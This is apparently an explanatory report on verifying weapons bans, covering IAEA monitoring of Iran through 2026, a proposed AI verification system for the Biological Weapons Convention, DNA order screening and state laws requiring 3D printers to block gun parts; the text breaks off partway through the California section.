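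Inspectors had no monitoring machines at a suspected secret site, so they had to ask Iran to let them visit. If Iran and the agency could not settle the matter in 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight members had 7 more days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had 3 days to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. The commission needed only five votes to decide, so the United States, its three European allies and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

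Iran might have used those 24 days to clean up, but uranium is hard to remove completely. Rauf, who formerly headed verification policy at the IAEA, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that samples inspectors took in 2019 and 2020 revealed nuclear work Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. But the deal also banned simulating nuclear explosions on computers, which leaves no uranium to find.

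### Iran removes the cameras

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected to its terms, including limits that would expire, and restored American sanctions. At the time, the agency was still confirming that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran kept to them for another year, then began to abandon them step by step.

The deterrent against cheating had also weakened. A penalty discourages cheating only if a party can avoid it by complying, and Iran now faced American sanctions either way. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months.

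On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal altogether. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to places a country has not declared as nuclear facilities. But inspectors kept access to the declared enrichment plants, and that April they verified that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, according to an article published by Georgia Tech.

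In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment it had accepted under the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency then lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record of where things are and what has happened to them, for centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. The agency expects never to restore this part of the record. Inspectors who returned could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they could not be sure these included all the ones it had made without monitoring.

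The agency continued to monitor the uranium itself under Iran's older safeguards agreement. In November 2024 Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, in retaliation for a critical resolution by the agency's board of 35 governments. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, of which the agency had verified 432.9. The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Iran's total enriched stockpile was 9,874.9 kilograms of uranium, nearly 49 times the limit in the deal.

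### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement because it had not explained signs of undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency that it was setting up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

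Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. In September it agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections, but it halted those steps after UN sanctions returned later that month. In November it declared the agreement over. By then inspectors had visited some of the 13 undamaged nuclear facilities, but Al-Monitor (2025) reported that they had not entered any of the seven damaged ones that had held nuclear material.

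In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether the uranium had moved. Rauf calculates that all of the 60% material would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide, so a lorry could carry several of them hidden from any satellite.

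The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In June, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. By then inspectors had regained access to one facility, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

Little had changed by late 2026. In a confidential report on 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA also could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Bushehr was still the only place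 inspectors had visited in the latest quarter.

The agency may recover more of its knowledge of the uranium than of the centrifuges, because it has records of how many tagged cylinders there were just before the war and what they held. But the bombing may have scattered some of the material or buried it in rubble. If inspectors found all but a tenth of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing part would still contain more than a significant quantity. They would then have to judge whether the bombs had destroyed it or Iran had hidden it.

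### Detection without an agreed response

The agency could report what it found, and its board could declare Iran in breach, but neither had forces to act with. Governments had to decide how to respond, and they did not agree.

| Date | What the agency found | What governments decided | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits | Washington considered the deal too weak | The United States left and restored sanctions |
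| April 2021 | Iran was enriching to 60% | Talks on reviving the deal produced no agreement | Iran went on enriching |
| June 2025 | Iran had not explained signs of undeclared material | The board found Iran in breach | Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants |
| September 2026 | Iran was still refusing most inspections | The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council | The referral added no sanctions |

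Governments knew about the 60% enrichment almost at once but disagreed about what it meant. The 2015 deal capped enrichment, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not, but Iran argued that the American withdrawal entitled it to stop complying. Better sensors could not have settled that argument. The agency found no credible signs that Iran was running a structured weapons programme, although it noted with concern that former senior officials had said Iran could build a weapon if it chose to.

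The board had not chosen the military response either. Its resolution of 12 June called on Iran to put things right, and Israel attacked the next day without Security Council authorisation. A vote held only a day earlier can hardly have been the reason for a campaign on that scale.

The 2015 deal provided a way around the Security Council veto, which had been a main point of dispute over the 1946 plan. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could veto their return, and any permanent member could force it by vetoing the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

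Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. PBS reported that Iran responded by halting the Cairo inspection agreement. In October, Iran told the UN that all the nuclear sanctions had ended. These events tested the idea that penalties should follow automatically. The mechanism formally restored the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but it could not make Iran accept inspectors.

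The board then reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger opposed and eight abstentions. The business news service bne IntelliNews pointed out that Russia or China could veto any new sanctions.

### Did the bombing enforce the ban?

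Supporters of the strikes can point to extensive destruction. Before the war Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges at its three declared enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that tracks nuclear programmes, concluded that the June 2025 attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges across the known sites. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the institute as finding "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. Trump went further, saying the United States had "obliterated" the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

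Rauf considers the strikes a major blow to monitoring as well as to the nuclear programme. In November 2026, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out. They accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026).

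Iran and its attackers both contributed to the loss of monitoring. Iran ended the monitoring of centrifuge production years before the first strike. But inspectors still visited the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, and could still account for nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60%. The bombing ended that access, and Iran then refused to restore it.

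Iran has a security reason for refusing, besides any wish to hide a violation. It told the agency that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while it remained under threat. If Iran declared where its uranium was, its enemies might bomb that site next. Iraq faced the same trade-off between transparency and security in the 1990s. Iran is still legally obliged to cooperate, and its fear of attack is not evidence that the uranium remains in peaceful use.

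Iran would very likely need longer to produce bomb material after the strikes, because it lost most of its known centrifuges. The strikes also made it much harder to estimate how long Iran would need. A small plant would be enough to turn the 60% uranium into bomb material, and the agency has had no reliable count of Iran's centrifuges since 2021. The agency's assessment had not changed in any major way after three months of renewed war in 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. The bombing therefore looks less effective at enforcing the ban than the damage to the plants suggests. It would look more effective if inspectors later found the uranium still buried and no secret plant.

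### AI for inspectors and for cheats

The agency collects far more images than people can comfortably review. Suppose its cameras in one country take 300,000 pictures a day and a reviewer needs one second for each. Reviewing one day's pictures would take 83 hours, or more than ten working days. If software could safely set aside 99% of them because nothing important had changed, one person could check the rest in 50 minutes. This would help little if the software also set aside the one picture that showed someone moving a cylinder.

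Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that the agency is applying machine learning to remote monitoring and inspections. They also mention "digital twins", computer models of a real plant that inspectors can compare with its sensor records. Software can flag unusual events in images and video, but their short account gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how much of the human review software could replace.

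In early work, researchers have combined AI with thermal satellite images, which can reveal heat from reactors or enrichment plants. Allison and Herzog call this work promising, but note that software still has trouble finding nuclear sites by itself because countries disguise them.

AI could also help a country hide a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog argue that language models could supply some of the expertise that a state would otherwise need specialists for, such as how to design and arrange centrifuges. Combined with 3D printing, this might let a country make parts at home instead of buying them through foreign suppliers that intelligence agencies watch. The programme would then need fewer people and leave fewer traces.

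They represent the contest with a simple index:

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

Here *P* is a country's ability to evade detection at time *t*, and *D* is the ability of other countries and organisations to detect it. The model starts *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30. A negative index favours the inspectors. In the model, AI improves *P* smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly. *D* improves in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade monitoring only after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

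A simplified version shows why the timing matters. If *P* rises by 10 points a year and *D* jumps by 20 every four years, the two are equal after three years. An upgrade in the fourth year puts the inspectors ahead again by 10 points, but by the seventh year the cheat leads by 20. Allison and Herzog do not offer their own figures as a forecast, and the result depends heavily on assuming that detection improves more slowly. It could reverse if inspectors adopted AI faster. Allison and Herzog doubt that this will happen easily, since useful software can wait years for testing or for governments to settle worries about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

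Allison and Herzog discuss the political scientist Alexander Montgomery's counterargument that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, which need practical skill and competent institutions. They answer that many countries will already have people who know how to use general-purpose AI. That is a good reason to expect wider use of AI, but building and running thousands of reliable centrifuges still takes materials and practice. Iran's position in late 2026 also depends less on new expertise than their argument might imply. Iran already knows how to enrich uranium to 60%, and the agency's most urgent problem is getting access for its inspectors.

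The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have discussed these risks at their 2026 review conference, which is normally held every five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The agency can use better software on images it already has without the conference's permission, but it needs a country's cooperation to put new cameras in that country's plants.

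## The proposal to verify the biological weapons ban with AI

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Its 189 members do not have to accept inspectors or monitoring equipment, such as the cameras and seals that Iran's nuclear deal required. In September 2025 President Donald Trump proposed an AI system to check whether countries are complying. More than a year later, no design had been made public. Without inspectors, such a system could rarely distinguish a weapons programme from work on vaccines.

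### Why germs are harder to monitor than uranium

A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and track. Germs multiply, so a biological weapons programme could start from a small sample, in a few rooms that look like any other laboratory from above. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) notes that the same machines and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, and that for this reason some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

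According to the observer Richard Guthrie in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the treaty prohibits everything relevant to biological weapons unless a country holds it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This wording covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, but it also means that the same fermentation tank can be legal or illegal depending on why a country holds it. The 1946 plan's ban on independent uranium mines would have avoided this problem.

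Members are supposed to send each other a yearly declaration about their laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and related laws. Only 60 had done so every year since 2020, and 35 had never sent one by mid-2025, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study from the Swedish institute SIPRI.

A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the Council's other ten members abstained.

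The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors and lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country. No member has used that power since the treaty took effect in 1997.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons ban in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. At Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, Soviet workers processed anthrax, according to Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*.

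In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

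Only then could outside scientists investigate in Sverdlovsk. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain. Because the secret police had confiscated the hospital records, the team had to reconstruct much of the information by going door to door. Software could have compared the map with the wind direction in seconds, but outsiders had lacked access to the city for 13 years.

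In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant facilities and accepted visits, and an international body could have investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Other countries also had objections, but the American refusal ended the talks because they required consensus.

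The two American objections can both be true of the same inspection. An inspector who visits a vaccine plant may learn how the company makes its product without learning whether anyone also uses the tanks for weapons. This is a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

### What the United States proposed

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders points out in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. In a statement for a UN committee that October, the United States (2025) described the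 idea more broadly, as "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools".

American officials said more on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva called *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could improve the yearly declarations, help countries fill them in, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Zanders notes that DiNanno raised verification only in the last paragraph of the speech and did not connect it with AI there. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how they would make sure such a system worked, the officials avoided the question.

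The officials also did not settle which data the system would use, who would run it, who could see its results or who would pay for it.

Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel. But on the day of the American event, Russian procedural objections cut the annual meeting of the treaty's members from three days to one, according to Guthrie's *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025). The American non-profit NTI welcomed Trump's announcement, but most governments said nothing, according to Zanders.

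Members had meanwhile been negotiating since 2022 in a consensus-based working group on strengthening the convention. By February 2026 they had agreed that a further group should study compliance and verification. The United States wanted to limit that study to the articles that ban the weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones, but many delegations resisted. In August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), American delegates raised questions about wording on legally binding measures, and India asked for any arrangement to apply equally to all members. By the end of that session, delegates had settled most of the text on verification, which only lists what the future group may discuss.

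Guthrie's daily reports from the two sessions describe no debate about an American AI system. The hardest disputes were about other matters, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls, a country's right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon. Members accept each paragraph only if they agree on the whole report, so a dispute over export licences could also block the new group on verification.

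The working group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on their report that week so that a conference in 2027 could adopt it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Guterres said AI makes biological weapons easier to obtain. He also reminded delegates that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

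### From public records to human investigators

The most detailed public outline of an AI system for verifying the ban comes from outside government. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes analysing information remotely, using the treaty's existing procedures.

Software would start by collecting the yearly declarations, along with scientific papers, patents, budgets, purchasing notices and public health reports. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) adds satellite images and data on procurement networks. Declarations arrive in several languages, some as scanned forms and some as free text, and a language model could turn them into tables that people can compare.

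Many of the declarations are not public, however. The Georgetown analysis cites an official count of 113 declarations, 74 of them restricted, which leaves 39 that anyone can read, from about a fifth of the treaty's members. If the members ran the system themselves, they could include the restricted declarations, but some countries might then declare less.

The software would next compare the records with one another. It could check a declared laboratory against satellite images, or this year's declaration against last year's. Smith and colleagues also discuss shared digital ledgers, which record when someone creates or changes a document. Such a ledger would make it much easier to notice an altered export certificate, but it would not stop a company from submitting a false one.

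The system would flag records that did not fit together. The Georgetown analysis gives the examples of a sharp change in a laboratory's purchases and a sudden drop in publications from a laboratory that used to publish a lot. Either could be a sign of secret weapons work, but a laboratory may also buy more because it has won a grant, or publish less because its leading scientist has retired. Even a missing declaration is weak evidence. Smith and colleagues attribute most gaps more to overstretched ministries than to political resistance.

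Open countries would also receive most of the flags. Suppose two countries have 100 laboratories each, the open one publishes 50 records per laboratory, the secretive one publishes 2, and the software wrongly flags 1% of records. The open country would receive 50 false flags and the secretive one would receive 2. A government could therefore look more compliant by publishing less, while the treaty needs governments to publish more.

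Training the software to make fewer mistakes would be hard, because only a few secret state biological weapons programmes are known, and the largest ones ran before most records were digital. Smith and colleagues describe using AI to verify compliance with this treaty as still largely conceptual.

People would then have to investigate the flags, which the Georgetown analysis treats only as leads. The country concerned would receive an explanation and have time to reply in writing, and other members could ask for formal consultations if they were not satisfied. Annett and colleagues at the US National Defense University likewise argue that AI cannot replace human judgement in decisions with such serious consequences. They want purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit, under constant human oversight.

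But the treaty has no investigators to receive the leads. Smith and colleagues point out that it also has no agreed procedure for challenging an AI's analysis or acting on it, so AI could make disagreements worse. When the nuclear agency monitored Iran, it could at least ask to visit a suspicious site and report a refusal to its board. If a country ignored a flag under the biological weapons treaty, it would face only the actions other governments separately chose to take.

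### Could AI tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant?

Because legality depends on purpose, a verification system would have to judge intent, which AI can only infer from what people buy, build, write and do. The inference works if lawful and unlawful projects leave different traces, but often they do not.

Around 2000 the US Defense Department built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to learn how easily a hostile state or terrorist group could do the same. It produced only harmless bacteria, and American officials considered the project defensive, but it would have looked much like a weapons plant to anyone who saw only the purchases and the building. In 2019 American officials had the same difficulty judging another country's work, when they raised concerns about experiments with marine neurotoxins in Chinese military laboratories that could lead to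 an antidote or a weapon.

Suppose one plant makes anthrax vaccine for cattle, and another makes anthrax for weapons while pretending to make the vaccine. Both buy tanks and nutrients, hire microbiologists, keep animals, restrict entry and publish little. As an invented example, suppose 1 in 1,000 such plants makes weapons, and each of these five traces appears at 90% of weapons plants and 80% of vaccine plants. Each trace is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as likely at a weapons plant. If the traces are independent, finding all five multiplies the odds that a plant makes weapons by 1.125⁵, or about 1.8, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.18%.

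More evidence of the same kind would hardly help, since even 20 such traces would raise the chance only to about 1%. The system would need evidence that is common at weapons plants and rare at vaccine plants.

| Evidence, added in turn | Weapons plants that show it | Vaccine plants that show it | Chance that this plant makes weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five shared traces | 90% for each | 80% for each | 0.18% |
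| Far more nutrients bought than the vaccine sold would require | 80% | 2% | 6.7% |
| A dangerous strain in the production tanks, where the vaccine needs a weakened one | 70% | 0.1% | 98% |

AI could find the mismatch in nutrients if it had both the purchase and the sales records. A similar mismatch helped expose Iraq's biological weapons program. In the 1990s UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons. The inspectors could press for an answer because Iraq had accepted inspections after losing a war.

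The last row of the table depends on a sample from inside the plant, which no satellite or database can supply. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to progress since 2001 in the use of open sources and in microbial forensics, the analysis of germs to work out their origin. These methods make a visit more valuable, but somebody still has to collect the sample, and the plant's operators might clean the tanks first if they had enough warning.

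The International Science Council (2025) considers inspections and lists of dangerous germs increasingly inadequate, and describes verification as a process for judging compliance. A list is a poor guide when scientists can use AI to design viruses that have never existed in nature, a problem the working group's chair raised in August 2026. In the vaccine example, however, a visit contributes far more than all the remote evidence combined.

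Witnesses and internal documents can reveal intent more directly, as Pasechnik's defection did. An AI that read every message between a laboratory and its government might find an order to make a weapon. But collecting those messages would be espionage, and governments that refused visits in 2001 are unlikely to agree to it. Intent can also change, so a plant that really makes vaccine this year could receive orders to make a weapon next year, and no analysis of its past would rule that out.

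### How much partial monitoring would achieve

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is sceptical of any international agreement to keep AI out of biological weapons work, and the objections also apply to verification. Governments first need to see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lewis thinks Russia and China are unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States, and that each additional participant makes agreement harder. Biological equipment is also so ordinary that earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries, and such places are difficult to check remotely without the host's consent.

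Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Lewis calls these biological weapons, but the American accusation concerned an ingredient of nerve gas. The case is still a fair warning about acting on remote evidence. An AI system would raise many more such suspicions, and some government might again treat one as proof.

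The slow talks in Geneva support Lewis's political argument. Lewis argues less convincingly that biological weapons are unattractive because they are hard to control and may infect the attacker. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons enough to run an enormous secret programme. Lewis also writes that nobody has used biological weapons except in two attacks, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car. But Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

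The best reply to the sceptics is that a system can make cheating harder without catching every cheat. Suppose a secret programme has to hide five things, such as its purchases and its staff, and has a 95% chance of hiding each. Its chance of hiding all five is then 77%. If better analysis cuts the chance for each to 80%, the chance of hiding all five falls to 33%. Being noticed would at first lead only to questions, and the risk of it would deter a government only if a real penalty might follow. Even so, a government that cheated would have to prepare consistent false records for years, and anyone who helped could later reveal the programme.

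Partial monitoring would work best against a programme like the Soviet one, which needed factories, suppliers and tens of thousands of workers. A violator could respond by keeping its programme small or placing it inside a real vaccine company. Hiding this way would seriously limit an army that wanted a large arsenal, but it would be much less of an obstacle for a group that wanted to start a single epidemic.

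More public analysis would also give governments more material for false accusations. Russia accused Ukraine in 2022 without help from AI, but a list of unexplained anomalies at Ukrainian laboratories would have made its complaint look stronger.

### Who would own the model and the data

Whoever ran the system would learn details about other countries' laboratories, suppliers and vaccine plants that would be useful to companies and spies. The operator would also choose the data, decide how suspicious a record must look to be flagged, and update the model. If nobody else could examine the software, a government that applied a stricter standard to its rivals than to its allies would be hard to catch.

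Fluegel suggests that the chance to export American AI could keep Trump interested in the treaty. This approach may work in Washington, but it would give other governments a reason to stay out. According to the Georgetown analysis, some of them are likely to resist any system that one country or company appears to control. The Soviet adviser Skobel'tsyn had the same objection to the atomic authority proposed in 1946.

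The treaty's support unit in Geneva would be a more neutral operator, but it has only a handful of staff and would probably have to buy the model from someone else. Members could also pool the data and let each government run its own software. If American, Chinese and Indian models independently flagged the same concern, it would be harder to dismiss as propaganda, although models trained on the same incomplete records could make the same mistakes. Smith and colleagues warn that many developing countries lack the computing power and expertise for such tools, so they would depend on someone else's analysis unless richer members paid for them to do their own.

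The Georgetown analysis proposes starting with a voluntary one-year trial, using public data and the declarations. The organisers would publish summaries but not the code or the model, so a country would find it difficult to check why the system had flagged it. They would judge the trial by whether declarations became more complete, how many questions members resolved, how many countries took part and whether they found it fair. These are sensible measures of whether governments would tolerate the system, but not of whether it could find a hidden weapons programme. To test that, one team could invent records of a secret programme and mix them with the real ones, without telling the people who run the system.

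## Gene synthesisers, 3D printers and chatbots that refuse weapon requests

The AI system proposed for the biological weapons ban would look for existing weapons programmes. Some machines used within countries act earlier, by blocking access to something a weapon-maker needs. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders with software, and AI companies train chatbots not to help people make weapons of mass destruction. New York and California have also passed laws that could require 3D printers to block the printing of guns.

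A refusal takes seconds and comes before the weapon exists, so nobody has to respond within the breakout time. It can also stop people who do not fear punishment. But it fails if the person can easily get the part or the answer somewhere else.

### How companies check orders for DNA

A scientist who needs a gene can send its DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus or toxin could try to order the genetic material for it the same way, without entering a laboratory that stores it.

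Companies that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with databases of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material that help a germ or toxin cause harm. Dangerous germs share many genes with harmless relatives, so a partial match is weak evidence of danger. The software also checks whether the closest match is to a dangerous organism or a harmless one. A specialist at the company reviews any order the software flags.

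The company also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a plausible use for the order. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus, so the company may accept an order from one customer that it would refuse from another. It must judge the customer's purpose, as anyone verifying the treaty ban on biological weapons would. But it can see the exact sequence and withhold the DNA until the customer explains the order satisfactorily.

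Private organisations built the first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, and the US government first published guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice. Many large suppliers, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

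Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* that screening software reliably recognised known dangerous proteins but missed many AI-designed variants. After the developers updated their software, it caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers estimated by computer which variants would work and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. The test shows that developers can quickly improve a filter once someone finds a weakness, if they cooperate.

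### Which DNA rules are binding

As of late 2026, no American law requires every synthetic DNA company to screen its orders. In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the screening rules.

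An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace this framework. More than a year later, Congress's research service could not determine whether they had done so, according to Legis1 (2026). A newer policy again covers federally funded science, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. A Senate bill, S.3741, would require binding regulations within a year of becoming law, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies* says some buyers in California may also face state requirements.

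Emily Leproust, the head of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, says there are "some companies that are not good actors". The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that in recent tests several American companies were willing to ship fragments of regulated viruses to home addresses without asking the buyers any questions.

A few companies that do not screen their orders can undo much of the others' work. Suppose companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones, while the rest do not screen. Screening would stop 76% of dangerous buyers who chose a company at random, but none of those who knew which companies did not screen and ordered from them. Better software at the companies that screen would not stop buyers who did this, which is a strong argument for making screening compulsory.

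Many companies want such a law. Leading suppliers and their trade associations have long asked for common rules, partly because companies that screen orders bear costs that careless competitors avoid. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also asks suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. The letter argues that these records would also deter misuse. They would be less of a deterrent to someone who did not expect to survive an attack.

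A national law would still leave the problem of foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares American efforts with initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that the United States could spread screening by making it a condition of selling to American customers. Foreign companies would then have a commercial reason to screen, even if their own governments did not require it. This looks more promising than the biological weapons talks in Geneva, where a single country can block agreement. But it would not reach companies that sell only elsewhere. Hopkins also warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules that govern them.

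### State laws on 3D printers

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of plastic or another material. People use these printers to make toys, artificial limbs and spare parts, but also guns without serial numbers, which the police find hard to trace. A federal report counts nearly 27,500 privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and reported in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, but does not give the number that were printed. Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, reports that recoveries of printed guns increased by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024.

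Several states already punish people who make guns without a licence. In 2026, legislators in New York, California and Washington considered regulating 3D printers as well.

| State and measure | What it would do | Legal status in late 2026 | When printer sellers must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, part of the state budget | Require printers to block gun parts | Law since 27 May 2026 | 2029, or later if experts find blocking unfeasible |
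| California, AB 2047 | Require printers to block guns and parts that turn them into machine guns | Law since 26 September 2026 | One year after the state issues rules, if it ever does |
| Washington, HB 2321 | Require printers to block gun parts | Died on 12 March 2026 | Never |
| Washington, HB 2320 | Restrict making guns with printers and computer-controlled milling machines | Law since 24 March 2026 | It does not require blocking |

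New York's law sets up a working group of experts in printing, AI, firearms and public safety. The group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, no rules are required until they decide that it is, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*. The law covers machines that carve an object out of a solid block as well as 3D printers.

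California's bill became much weaker before it passed. The June version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have banned the sale of printers without blocking software from 1 December 2029, set penalties for sellers of up to $25,000 per violation, and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that legislators removed the civil penalties in August, along with an exemption for industrial printers.

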